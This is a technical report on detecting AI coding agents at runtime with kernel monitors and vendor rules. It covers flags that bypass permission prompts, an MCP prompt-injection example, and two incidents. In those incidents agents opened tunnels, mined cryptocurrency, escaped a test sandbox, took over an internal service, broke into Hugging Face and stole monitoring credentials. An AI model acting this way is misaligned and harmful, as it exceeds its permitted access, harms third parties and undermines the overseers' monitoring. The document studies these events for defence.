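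The rule for sensitive file reads covers the case from the previous section, in which a process in the agent's tree opens a file such as a private key or a store of cloud credentials. An alert shows which process opened the file and, if attribution works, which agent started the chain of processes, but not whether the agent had a legitimate reason to read it. A user may have asked for help with a failed login, or the agent may have run Amazon's command-line tool, which reads the credentials file to sign in.

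Rules of this kind needed a lot of maintenance even before Sysdig wrote any for agents. Sysdig's *Falco Rules Changelog* lists changes on three consecutive days in March 2025 to reduce false positives in "Find AWS Credentials". It lists the same kind of change to "Read sensitive file untrusted" four times between 22 February and 13 March that year.

The last behaviour is starting an agent with its safety controls disabled. Hernández and Lo Prete describe this as their most straightforward detection because the evidence is in the command line. Their post doesn't list the options that the rule matches, but Elastic's rule includes `--dangerously-skip-permissions` for Claude Code, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` for Codex CLI and `--yolo` for both Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. An alert shows that the agent started with weaker controls, not that it did anything harmful. An attacker could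 add one of these options by changing a shell alias or a build configuration, but developers also use them on purpose in unattended builds, where nobody is there to approve each command. Elastic suggests exceptions for approved sandboxes and build systems.

Hernández and Lo Prete say the alert fires before the agent has done anything, which gives the defender a chance to intervene. But at the pace of their captured session, the agent would run a command every two seconds, leaving a person very little time to act. An automatic response might be fast enough. Elastic's version runs only every five minutes, so an agent could finish a short task before the alert appears.

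No one has published figures on how often any of the four Sysdig rules fires during ordinary work. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* gives such figures for a detector that reads agents' messages and tool calls instead of kernel events. Snowflake reviewed 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21 as dangerous activity and 561 as authorised engineering and security work, leaving 28 unresolved. Sysdig's rules might do much better or worse, since they look for different things. A buyer would want a similar count before letting alerts interrupt anyone's work.

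### One read, several possible attacks

Hernández and Lo Prete design their rules to detect the behaviour an attack produces, whatever kind of attack it is. A kernel monitor cannot observe prompt injection, which takes place inside the model, but the manipulated agent still has to open a file to steal it. The researchers also prefer rules about specific actions because they consider normal agent behaviour too varied for a simple baseline, a point other researchers dispute.

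One of Magallon's examples is a good test. Agents often connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface whose servers describe each tool in ordinary text for the model to read. In the example, a user approves a tool called `weather_lookup`, whose description contains a hidden instruction to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and pass it to the tool's server.

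If the model follows the instruction, the agent opens the key file itself or starts a program that does, and a rule for sensitive file reads fires. The same rule fires if the attacker rewords the instruction and puts it in a code comment or a package's README file, because the agent still has to open the key file. A filter that searched tool descriptions for suspicious text would miss this second attack.

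The principle works well in this example, but the semantic gap remains, because the same call would appear if the user had asked the agent to find out why an SSH login was failing. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need the user's request and the text the agent had read. The alert may also come too late. The agent can send the key in its request to the weather server, perhaps over a connection that is already open, so there may be no new `connect` call to block.

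A rule based on the right principle can still miss the file because of a detail in its condition. Magallon's sample rule covers everything under `/root/.ssh` and any path containing the word "credentials". If the agent runs as the user `dev`, its key is under `/home/dev/.ssh`, and the rule does not match. The rule would also match a harmless source file called `test_credentials.py`. Magallon calls it a starting point that is not ready for production.

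Some credentials are not in a sensitive file. In another of Magallon's examples, a malicious comment in a proposed code change leads an agent in a build system to run a script. The script collects credentials from environment variables, which are already in its memory when it starts, so it can read them without a system call. It also reads `.git/config`, which Git opens during normal work, so a rule for that file would either fire constantly or have to exempt Git.

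Magallon also describes a demonstration from July 2025 in which researchers at General Analysis hid instructions in a customer-support ticket. A coding agent in the Cursor editor, which had privileged access to a Supabase database, read integration tokens from private tables and wrote them back to the ticket. The tokens were rows in a remote database, so a rule about local files would not have matched the access. Hernández and Lo Prete say the attacks they reviewed all ended in observable system calls. This one did too, but the calls were probably ordinary traffic to a database the agent was allowed to use.

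### Fields for agents in Sysdig's rules

The March detections used standard Falco building blocks, according to Carter (2026), in *Runtime security for AI coding agents*, Sysdig's product announcement. A user of open-source Falco could therefore write similar rules but would have to do the work of identifying each agent. Sysdig has since added fields to Sysdig Secure that do some of this work. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* includes these:

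| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `coding_agent.name` | The agent, such as `claude_code`, `codex` or `gemini` |
| `coding_agent.session_root_pid` | Process ID of the agent at the top of the tree |
| `coding_agent.approval_mode` | The session's effective approval setting |
| `coding_agent.sandbox_mode` | The effective sandbox setting, for Codex only |
| `coding_agent.mcp.added_servers` | MCP servers that a change to the configuration added |
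| `coding_agent.tool.input_command` | Command in the agent's tool call |
| `coding_agent.session_id` | The agent's own identifier for the session |

For system-call and file events, Sysdig identifies the agent when its top-level process calls `execve`. Rules can then refer to the agent by name instead of repeating a list of paths and arguments. Investigators can use the field containing the top-level process's ID to distinguish two sessions of the same agent on one machine.

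The approval field also covers a case that a rule checking only the command line would miss. If a user disables approvals in a configuration file, the agent starts with no suspicious option. For Codex, the field gives the result of combining the command line, the user's profile and the configuration. Other fields list newly allowed permissions in Claude Code's settings and newly trusted projects in Codex's, so a rule can catch a change before the next session begins.

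The MCP fields could help with the weather example because they record which server someone added to an agent's configuration and the command that starts it. A security team could set an alert for any server it has not approved, but this would not help if an approved server later changed its tool descriptions.

Some fields come from hooks, points at which the agent program reports a tool call before or after carrying it out. Hook events contain the tool name, command and target file as the agent described them, while system-call events show what the resulting processes did. Both include the session identifier, so an investigator can compare them. For example, a hook event might contain only the command `make test`, while the system-call events from the same session show a Python script opening a private key.

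Combining the two brings back some of the dependence on the agent that Hernández and Lo Prete wanted to avoid. Claude Code reports its approval mode in hook events. Otherwise, Sysdig reads the mode from the session transcript, a file the agent writes. An attacker who controls the agent might be able to falsify either source. The system-call record does not have this weakness, but it does not include the approval mode.

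### Seven processes for each logged action

On 4 November 2026, Sysdig announced the general release of AI Defense, a product that monitors agents and can block their actions. According to the announcement, each action that an agent logs involves about seven processes. Sysdig called this an early insight and did not say how many sessions it had examined, which agents they involved or how it had counted the processes. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* repeated the number without these details. The initial release was for macOS and Windows, so the data may come mainly from laptops and may not apply to Linux containers.

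The figure is lower than the about 13 `execve` events per iteration in the March session, but the two are compatible. A process can call `execve` more than once, as when a wrapper script replaces itself with the real program. The March number also comes from 10 seconds of one agent's work, and the average for a different set of tasks could easily be half as large.

In the announcement, Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's founder and chief technology officer, says that a mismatch between what an agent reports and what it does counts as a detection. Comparing the two records this way is sensible, but if a typical action involves seven processes, a monitor cannot treat every process missing from the agent's log as a mismatch. For example, an agent that reports `make test` would be expected to run a compiler. A test script that connects to an unfamiliar server is more suspicious, though it may only be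 downloading test data.

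## When an agent's ordinary work looks like an attack

Security companies wrote many of their detection rules with human intruders in mind, and coding agents now trigger them during ordinary work. An agent trying to get a test to pass may look for passwords, download tools and try another tool if the first one fails, just as an intruder would.

### A week of alerts on Windows

In July 2026, the security company Sophos published *When AI agents look like attackers*, which analyses seven days of June data from the company's behavioural detection engine on customers' Windows computers. The data covers processes that a coding agent started, directly or through other programs.

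Some of the engine's rules block an action, while others silently record it. Credential access accounted for 56.2% of the blocking matches and execution of suspicious commands for 28.8%. The largest categories of silent matches were evasion of defences (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%), which normally covers traffic between malware and its operator. Here the matches came from agents' network calls, child processes and command lines.

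These percentages count machines, not alerts, so a machine where a rule fired a hundred times counts once. Sophos gives no absolute numbers, and the sample may have been small. The blocking percentages fit a total of only 73, with 41 under credential access, but they also fit larger totals. Sophos also doesn't say how many harmless actions the engine examined, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

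The examples are more informative. One involves GStack, a pack of agent skills, which are instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task.

| Rule | What the agent did | Task behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `Creds_3b` | Claude Code used GStack's browsing skill, which decrypted stored browser data with PowerShell | Automating a browser session |
| `Creds_6a` and `Creds_2d` | Claude closed the browser's processes and ran a Python script that read its credential stores | Unknown |
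| `Exec_16a` | Agents wrote PowerShell commands with string formatting that attackers use to disguise code | Writing scripts, with no further detail |
| `Lateral_1b` and `Exec_5a` | Codex tried to download a file with `certutil`, then with `bitsadmin`, two built-in Windows tools that attackers often misuse | Installing Python from its official website |
| `Persist_2a` | Cursor tried to write a script to the Windows startup folder | Possibly launching an application called EZConvert |
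| Adaptive Attack Protection | Agents tried to run little-known executables | Unknown, though none of the files appeared malicious |

Only the browser session and the Python download have a reasonably clear innocent explanation. In the Python script case, a process in Claude's process tree also listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager, and someone had started the agent with its permission prompts disabled. Sophos says the listing alone would be enough for one of its analysts to contact the customer.

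In every example, the rule correctly identified the behaviour it was written for, but it would be a mistake to conclude that an intruder was responsible. Sophos used to treat a switch from one blocked tool to another as a sign of a live attacker, because a simple script would just fail. Codex made the same switch after about ten minutes of failed attempts with `certutil`.

### What carries over to Linux containers

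Most of the specific techniques do not apply to Linux containers. Linux has no Credential Manager, `certutil` or Windows startup folder, and an agent's container seldom holds anyone's browser passwords. The percentages don't apply either, because they depend on Sophos's rules and its customers' machines.

Behaviour that comes from the agent's control loop should appear on any operating system. After an error message, an agent tries another way to finish the task, so one in a container may switch from `curl` to `wget` to a Python script when a download fails. Agents on Linux also generate long, oddly formatted commands that can resemble disguised code. If an agent compiles and runs a program, a rule against executables that were not in the container's image will fire, much as Sophos's engine reacted to little-known files.

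Falco may produce fewer alerts, however. Codex tried `bitsadmin` because Sophos had blocked `certutil`. Falco would not have blocked either tool, so the first download attempt would probably have succeeded and produced one alert instead of several.

### A tunnel on a developer's Mac

An analyst may need several days of records to judge a single session. *Living off the coding agent* (Elastic, 2026) describes a developer's Mac where Claude Code was in regular use and alerts had been accumulating since 20 July 2026.

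On that day, Elastic's software classed some VPN and tunnelling programs as malicious, a label legitimate VPN clients sometimes receive. The next day, a Python script contacted an analytics service. On 22 July, a rule that fires when an AI tool starts another program produced a surge of alerts. That rule fires even for `git status`. It also fires when Claude Code reads its own login token from the Mac's password store, which looks like theft but is documented behaviour.

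On 23 July, a shell running under Claude Code repeatedly requested a login page at a temporary public address until the page responded, then submitted a username and password and fetched a summary of spending figures. The address belonged to a free tunnelling service, which makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet without firewall changes. In the same session, the agent's processes opened a tunnel through Cloudflare and installed LaunchAgents, macOS entries that start programs automatically. One was a watchdog set to run every 60 seconds.

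Elastic's analysts found this session through two searches. One started from a domain with a poor reputation that the agent's processes had contacted, and the other from a group of related alerts, including one for persistence set up by an AI tool. No single rule covered the whole sequence.

The session stood out from the earlier noise because process lineage linked the agent to a combination of actions: sending a password through a tunnel, opening a local service to the internet and setting up that service to stay available after a restart. A large number of child processes would have meant little, since ordinary coding produces them too. The domain's reputation was also weak evidence, because both developers and attackers use free tunnels.

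Even so, the records did not establish an attack. The developer may have been managing a dashboard remotely with the agent's help, though Elastic does not rule out something more serious. It advises analysts not to close such alerts automatically just because the parent process is a trusted agent. It also advises them to treat child-process alerts as background until something like a stolen secret or a tunnel appears.

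A Linux container could produce similar evidence, because a tunnel works in much the same way there. But a Falco rule tests one event at a time, so another system would have to group the alerts by container, process lineage and time.

### What share of alerts are true?

The share of alerts that are true is called precision. It depends on three quantities:

- **p**, the prevalence, is the share of events that are malicious.
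- **d**, the detection rate, is the share of malicious events that raise an alert.
- **f**, the false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless events that raise an alert.

```
precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
```

The numerator is the share of all events that are malicious and raise an alert. The denominator adds the harmless events that raise one.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this formula to a hypothetical network that produces a million audit records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which makes the prevalence 0.00002. Even if the system detects every malicious record and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alerts are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false.

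The detection rate matters much less in this example. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, reducing the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers precision from about 67% to 58%. Harmless records outnumber malicious ones by about 50,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them can produce more false alerts than true ones.

A busy agent generates harmless events quickly. The session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded had 64 process starts in 10 seconds, or 23,040 an hour if the agent kept up that pace. At that rate, a rule that falsely matched one process start in 10,000 would raise about 2.3 false alerts an hour. Both the sustained pace and the match rate are assumptions, and the pace is probably too high for most sessions, which include long waits for the model.

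At those rates, 20 agents working an eight-hour day would produce about 370 false alerts. Suppose one process start in a million is malicious and the rule detects 90% of the malicious ones. Precision is then about 0.9%, or one true alert in 112. Detecting every malicious process start would raise precision only to about 1%, while cutting false matches to one in 100,000 process starts would raise it to about 8%.

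These numbers may overstate the workload for analysts because false alerts often come in groups. If an agent runs the same harmless command fifty times, an analyst can dismiss all fifty alerts together.

The formula also shows why a rule's precision in a test may be misleading. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested ways to find unapproved agents on a Windows workstation. One rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that had a connection to the port used for encrypted web traffic and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. It caught nine of 12 synthetic agents but also flagged four of nine harmless workloads. Those four were `npm install` and three "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as agents but contacted an ordinary online service instead of a model.

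The rule's precision was 69%, but more than half of the workloads in the test were agents. If one workload in a hundred were an agent, precision would be below 2% at the same detection and false-alarm rates. The researchers deliberately included harmless workloads that resembled agents, so the rule might raise fewer false alarms on an ordinary machine. Nine harmless workloads are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

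### Can an agent have a baseline?

Magallon argues that judging each workload against its own baseline, which could otherwise reduce false alarms, fails for agents. A web server makes the same system calls and contacts the same hosts from day to day, so a deviation is worth investigating. An agent's behaviour changes with each prompt, and randomness in the model can produce different actions even with the same prompt. Many actions that look suspicious are also part of an agent's normal work.

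Hernández and Lo Prete share this doubt, comparing agents to people using a computer interactively, but they still call behavioural profiling promising.

ARMO, another security vendor, sells baselines for agents and claims that they work. Each company's position suits the product it sells. ARMO builds one profile for each Deployment, the Kubernetes object that manages identical copies of a workload, so the profile persists when individual copies stop. ARMO says the profile stabilizes after two to four weeks of observation.

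In experiments, agents' actions vary on identical tasks, though often within a fairly small range. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs of four models, in which an agent produced an average of about 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences from the same input, depending on the model.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of tool sequences averaged 0.87, and the similarity of the arguments passed to the tools averaged 0.69. Argument similarity averaged 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clearer ones.

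These results are less encouraging for coding agents than for the agents Yagubyan tested, which had separate simulated tools for tasks such as searching email and creating calendar events. A coding agent usually has one general tool for running shell commands, so checking a Git repository and uploading a private key may differ only in the tool's arguments. The experiments also repeated the same request, whereas a developer gives an agent new tasks all day.

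Magallon's objection therefore seems sound for a general coding agent, but a baseline can work for a narrower workload. A model server is the easiest case because its code is fixed. *BEACON* shows one way to learn a baseline for such a container, which is to run it several times under different conditions and record its system calls with eBPF, leaving out those made during container setup. The administrator may need to repeat the process after a software update, since the update can change the server's behaviour.

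A single-purpose agent is harder to monitor but still manageable. An agent that sorts support tickets may receive any text, yet it needs the same few tools for every ticket. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a proposal for securing agents on Kubernetes, recommends recording a baseline of the agent's requests to the system that controls the cluster, then raising an alert if the agent makes a new type of request or tries to work in a part of the cluster it has never used. The proposal also suggests watching for attempts to open a Kubernetes access token in a sandbox that should not contain one. This second check needs no learning period because the sandbox's configuration defines the expected behaviour.

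Even a general coding agent has a main program whose code stays the same between updates. STIDE, one of the detectors compared in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), learns which sequences of six system calls normally occur in an agent's core processes and reports new sequences. Such a baseline can leave out the varied commands the agent runs for its user, but it may then miss an attack carried out entirely through those commands.

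With an allow-list of network destinations, a company doesn't need to predict which commands an agent will run. It might permit connections only to the model's API, a package registry and its code-hosting service. A connection anywhere else violates the policy, whatever prompt the agent is responding to. Magallon recommends restrictions like this, with the sandbox's limits as the baseline.

Such a list takes some work to maintain because the IP addresses in `connect` calls can change and unrelated sites may share them. In one of Canale and Soulis's experiments, agents kept connections open for six minutes, but after 295 seconds the detector could no longer identify any of the services from Windows' record of recent name lookups. Sending all traffic through a proxy that checks names can avoid this problem. An attacker could still steal data through a permitted destination, for example by making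 the agent upload a key to another account on the code-hosting service.

### What an exception costs

If one build tool caused 80% of the false alerts in the example above, an exception for it would cut them from 2.3 an hour to under 0.5. But the rule would also miss any attack that used the build tool in the same way, and nothing in the remaining alerts would show this gap.

The broadest exception would cover every process that an agent starts. In April 2026, the security company Field Effect responded to an incident in which an attacker had tricked a user into running malware through a Cursor agent session. The agent's processes ran the malicious commands, and less than two minutes passed between the first download and the upload of stolen data. An exception this broad would have silenced the alerts about those commands.

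Narrower exceptions keep more coverage. The table shows three choices for a hypothetical rule that reports downloads in an agent's container.

| Exception | Noise removed | Coverage lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every process under the agent | All alerts about the agent's downloads | Any malicious download through the agent |
| Every use of `curl` | Routine and unusual downloads with `curl` | Any malicious download with `curl` |
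| `curl` connecting to the company's package server | Routine package downloads | Malicious packages from that server |

The last exception should check the actual destination, not search the command line for the package server's name. Otherwise an attacker could include that name in a command that downloads from somewhere else.

Sophos has adjusted its old PowerShell rule to reduce false alarms from agents. It argues that other rules should keep firing because decrypting browser credentials or writing to a startup folder is risky whoever does it. A security team can group repeated alerts from these rules or lower their priority, which saves time and keeps the evidence. Elastic, for example, treats child-process alerts as background.

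Canale and Soulis removed a false alarm from their detector, but the change made some agents harder to detect. An early version treated any process with the setting `OPENAI_BASE_URL` as connected to a model. Developers use this setting to send an agent's requests through another server, and programs can inherit it from the user's account. A harmless PowerShell script that repeatedly ran `git` therefore looked like an agent. The researchers changed the rule to require an outgoing connection and ignore inherited settings. The revised detector misses an agent that inherits the setting and uses it to reach a model through an unfamiliar server, unless other evidence identifies the connection.

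## Two laboratory incidents: ROME and the OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion

Most of the alerts in the previous section probably came from agents doing ordinary work. In two incidents at AI developers, however, agents went far beyond their tasks. Monitoring detected both, but the people who received the alerts misjudged their meaning or severity.

### Firewall alerts during ROME's training

A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba developed ROME, an open-source language model for agents, built on Qwen3-MoE. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes its training. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The agent worked in sandboxes, isolated environments where it could call tools and run code. The system that manages them can run tens of thousands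 at once.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, not Falco, reported a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, such as a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their system telemetry and the records of training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. In the model's logs for those episodes, they found that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

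In one case, the agent had opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. Because the connection started from the inside, it could let someone outside get past a firewall that blocks only incoming connections. The developers also found that the agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. According to the paper, the agent had not been prompted to open a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks required neither.

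The model's logs are the important evidence, because matching times could easily mislead. With thousands of sandboxes running at once, almost any firewall alert would coincide with some agent running code. But the paper's account doesn't reproduce the logs or give the number of episodes involved, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The developers describe the behaviour as a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning. That may be right, but they report no experiment that tests it, and it is hard to see how mining would have earned a better score on a programming task.

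The researchers responded by changing the training data. They built tasks with hidden security traps, such as a coding task that could lead the agent to modify privileged system files, and paired them with examples of safe behaviour.

### Counterfactual: Falco on ROME's training servers

The table describes a hypothetical setup in which the sandboxes were ordinary containers and Falco was monitoring the kernels of their host machines. It shows what Falco could have recorded and which stock rules might have matched.

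| Activity | Possible kernel records | Stock rule that might have matched | How the activity could escape the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | Start of an SSH client with its command line, and a connection to the external address | "Disallowed SSH Connection Non Standard Port" | The tunnel used the standard port, or a program other than the usual SSH client |
| Mining | Start of the mining program, and a connection to a mining service | "Drop and execute new binary in container" | The miner ran inside a program that was already in the image, such as Python |
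| Probing the internal network | Connection attempts to many internal addresses | "Launch Suspicious Network Tool in Container" | The agent wrote its own short script instead of using a well-known scanner |

Falco's rule for known cryptominers would not have helped, because it came out in 2026, after the paper.

The rule about new binaries has the best chance of catching a downloaded miner, but the alert would have been hard to spot among the alerts for programs that ROME's agents compiled and ran for their tasks. A rule for connections to unapproved destinations would probably have worked better, and could have covered both the tunnel and the mining. The firewall was already enforcing a similar policy.

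Falco might therefore have added little to the detection and more to the investigation. The firewall alerts pointed to training servers, each of which may have been running many sandboxes. A kernel record would have included the container, the process and its command line, so the team could have gone straight to one sandbox's episode instead of comparing timestamps across the system.

Process lineage would have made a faulty network setting a less likely explanation, but it would not have ruled out an intruder, who could have broken into a sandbox and started the same programs from the same parent process. The team would still have needed the model's output to show that the agent had chosen these actions. AgentSight is designed to link a model's output to its actions in this way.

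### GPU work in the kernel's record

Mining on a GPU is particularly hard to recognise from system calls. On Linux, a program usually accesses an Nvidia GPU by opening device files such as `/dev/nvidia0`. It then uses `ioctl`, a general-purpose system call for device commands, to reserve GPU memory and set up queues for its work. The program can often then submit calculations by writing to memory it shares with the device, without making a system call each time.

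A kernel monitor can record that a process opened the GPU and sent it commands, but these device calls alone do not show whether the GPU is multiplying matrices to train a neural network or computing hashes to mine cryptocurrency. Both kinds of program open the same files, make the same kinds of `ioctl` call and may keep the GPU busy for hours.

Measuring how busy the GPUs are would not reliably show whether a miner was running either. ROME's training system can move GPUs between generating new attempts and updating the model, and some sit partly idle while the slowest attempts finish. A miner that used this spare capacity might not slow training enough for anyone to notice.

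Context is more useful. If tasks in the sandboxes don't normally need a GPU, an administrator can write a rule for any unexpected program that opens one. For a fictional image called `task-sandbox`, the condition could be:

```
evt.type in (open, openat, openat2)
and fd.num >= 0
and fd.name startswith /dev/nvidia
and container.image.repository contains task-sandbox
and not proc.exepath in (permitted_gpu_programs)
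```

This rule would report a miner, but also an agent that tries to speed up a legitimate calculation. If the tasks include machine-learning work, the list of permitted programs would have to include Python, and the rule would then not report a miner written in Python. A connection to a mining service is better evidence, and in ROME's case the firewall reported mining-like traffic.

### Warnings at OpenAI before the intrusion

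More dates are available for the second incident because both companies published reports. Hugging Face runs a platform on which people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents running OpenAI models broke into part of its production systems while OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had not intended the intrusion, and the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks.

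In the test, ExploitGym, a model must find a flaw in software and write code that exploits it. OpenAI switched off some safeguards because they could hide the models' full abilities. The agents ran in containers on a research system that was meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers with more safeguards, also took part.

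Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on an internal service that supplied software packages.

People at OpenAI had several chances to spot the problem early. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a tool that OpenAI describes only as a "cybersecurity monitoring tool" raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

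OpenAI does not explain that advice. Perhaps the alert seemed to have an innocent explanation, since a port sweep is a natural thing for an agent to try in a hacking test. The responders had found the right source, but the agents' task was to exploit a particular piece of software, which did not include searching OpenAI's research network.

The agents' heavy use of the package service made it unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI's monitoring systems raised another alert, and this time responders found that the agents had taken over the service with administrator rights. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials the same day. By 6 July they had deployed a rebuilt version with tighter restrictions, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

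By then, the responders who handled the June alert had known about the message board for more than a week. Yet OpenAI says that when the service was rebuilt, the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of the board or the significance of its messages. An agent reached the internet again in the first minutes of 8 July (UTC), and later that day agents set up a new message board.

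### Detection at Hugging Face

The agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. They ran their own commands on a production machine there that afternoon. By the early hours of 12 July, they had administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says the company detected the intrusion through a combination of signals in its security records. Its detection system uses a language model to separate such signals from the daily noise.

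Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline. A summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, is less favourable to the detection system. According to the summary, several security tools produced signals during the attack, including runtime analysis and the system that collects security logs, but nobody connected the signals in time and the alerts did not get high enough priority. The two accounts are compatible if the connection between the signals became clear only late in the attack.

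The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access and almost 58 hours after the first data left the production machine. Hugging Face's timeline starts earlier, on 9 July, because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. It lists about 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute.

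The intrusion was hard to follow because it involved so many actions. Hugging Face, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), says AI agents increase the number of routes an attacker can try, the speed at which it can replace failed ones and the amount of evidence defenders must interpret. Some of the evidence was also encoded. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

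Hugging Face used language models for this analysis too, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. The company also fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement.

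Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* suggests that the biggest lesson may be the lack of visibility into agents' actions. That doesn't quite fit noze's account, in which the tools recorded important parts of the attack and the failure was in connecting and prioritising them. More visibility might have helped, but it would also have given the defenders more records to sort through.

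A claim by Elastic has the same difficulty. After Hugging Face published its timeline, Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to its own rules, which are separate from Falco's, and said they already covered such behaviour. A rule that matches a known attack in hindsight may well be useful, but Hugging Face already had alerts. It would be harder to show that Elastic's alerts would have stood out from everything else on a Saturday morning.

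### How OpenAI found the connection

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had driven the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual calls to services that manage identities and permissions. The calls came from accounts associated with the package service. Agents in later ExploitGym runs were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The calls were unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

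Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had gained full control of the machine running one of their containers and read 956 secrets from a storage service, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with the tool.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the agents to the intrusion by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly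 on 21 July.

For the next few weeks, most of the public detail came from the victim, Hugging Face. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) drew attention to the difference between the two companies' accounts. OpenAI's technical report has since filled many of the gaps, and it describes the warnings that OpenAI missed.

### From signal to action

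No delay times are available for ROME because the paper's account of the incident gives no dates.

| Signal | First interpretation | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall alerts on ROME's training servers | Ordinary network fault or break-in | The team traced the traffic to the agent and later changed its training data | Unknown, but the alerts recurred across several runs |
| OpenAI's port-sweep alert, 27 June | Activity from a hacking test, with no need to stop it | OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July | 22 days |
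| OpenAI's alert about the package service, 5 July | A takeover of that service | OpenAI took the service offline but resumed the tests on 7 July | Same day, for the service alone |
| Signals at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Separate alerts with too low a priority | Hugging Face cut off network access on 13 July | Up to about 58 hours |
| OpenAI's alert about identity services, 19 July | Unexpected behaviour by agents in a hacking test | OpenAI began stopping the tests | About five and a half hours |

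ROME's developers took the alerts seriously but misjudged the cause, and they could look for an agent's tool calls only once they suspected the agent. Better process records might have helped them. Such records would probably not have changed the decision at OpenAI, where responders identified the agents as the source of the June alert but misjudged the danger. They needed a clear limit on what a hacking test was allowed to do and a rule for what to do when an agent crossed it.

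On 5 July, OpenAI quickly dealt with the damaged service and repaired the route the agents had used, but it did not address the agents' behaviour, and they soon found another route. A repair is a reasonable response to a software flaw, but it was a poor one here because the agents would keep looking for flaws as soon as the tests resumed.

OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did the busiest part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say whether the timing affected its decisions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

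### OpenAI's assessment of its safeguards

OpenAI concludes that prevention, detection and response each need several overlapping, independent controls. No single control should be considered fully reliable, because groups of agents can search quickly for gaps and may attack the controls themselves. As the stolen sensor credentials illustrate, a monitor is not independent of the system it monitors if agents can reach its credentials from that system.

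The company is adding sensors to the host machines to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges, though it does not say whether the sensors use eBPF. It also now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines. Their separate kernels isolate the code better than ordinary containers do, but limit what a monitor in the host's kernel can record.

OpenAI also argues, based on tests it ran after the incident, that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity. It engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of the investigation, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to review the models' behaviour, but it describes the safeguard results below as its own findings, some of them preliminary.

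One claim is that the filters on OpenAI's products would have classed the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is plausible because the test requires working exploits. But for the same reason, the filters would presumably also have flagged agents that stayed within their tasks, so this result is little evidence of whether the filters could recognise a break-out.

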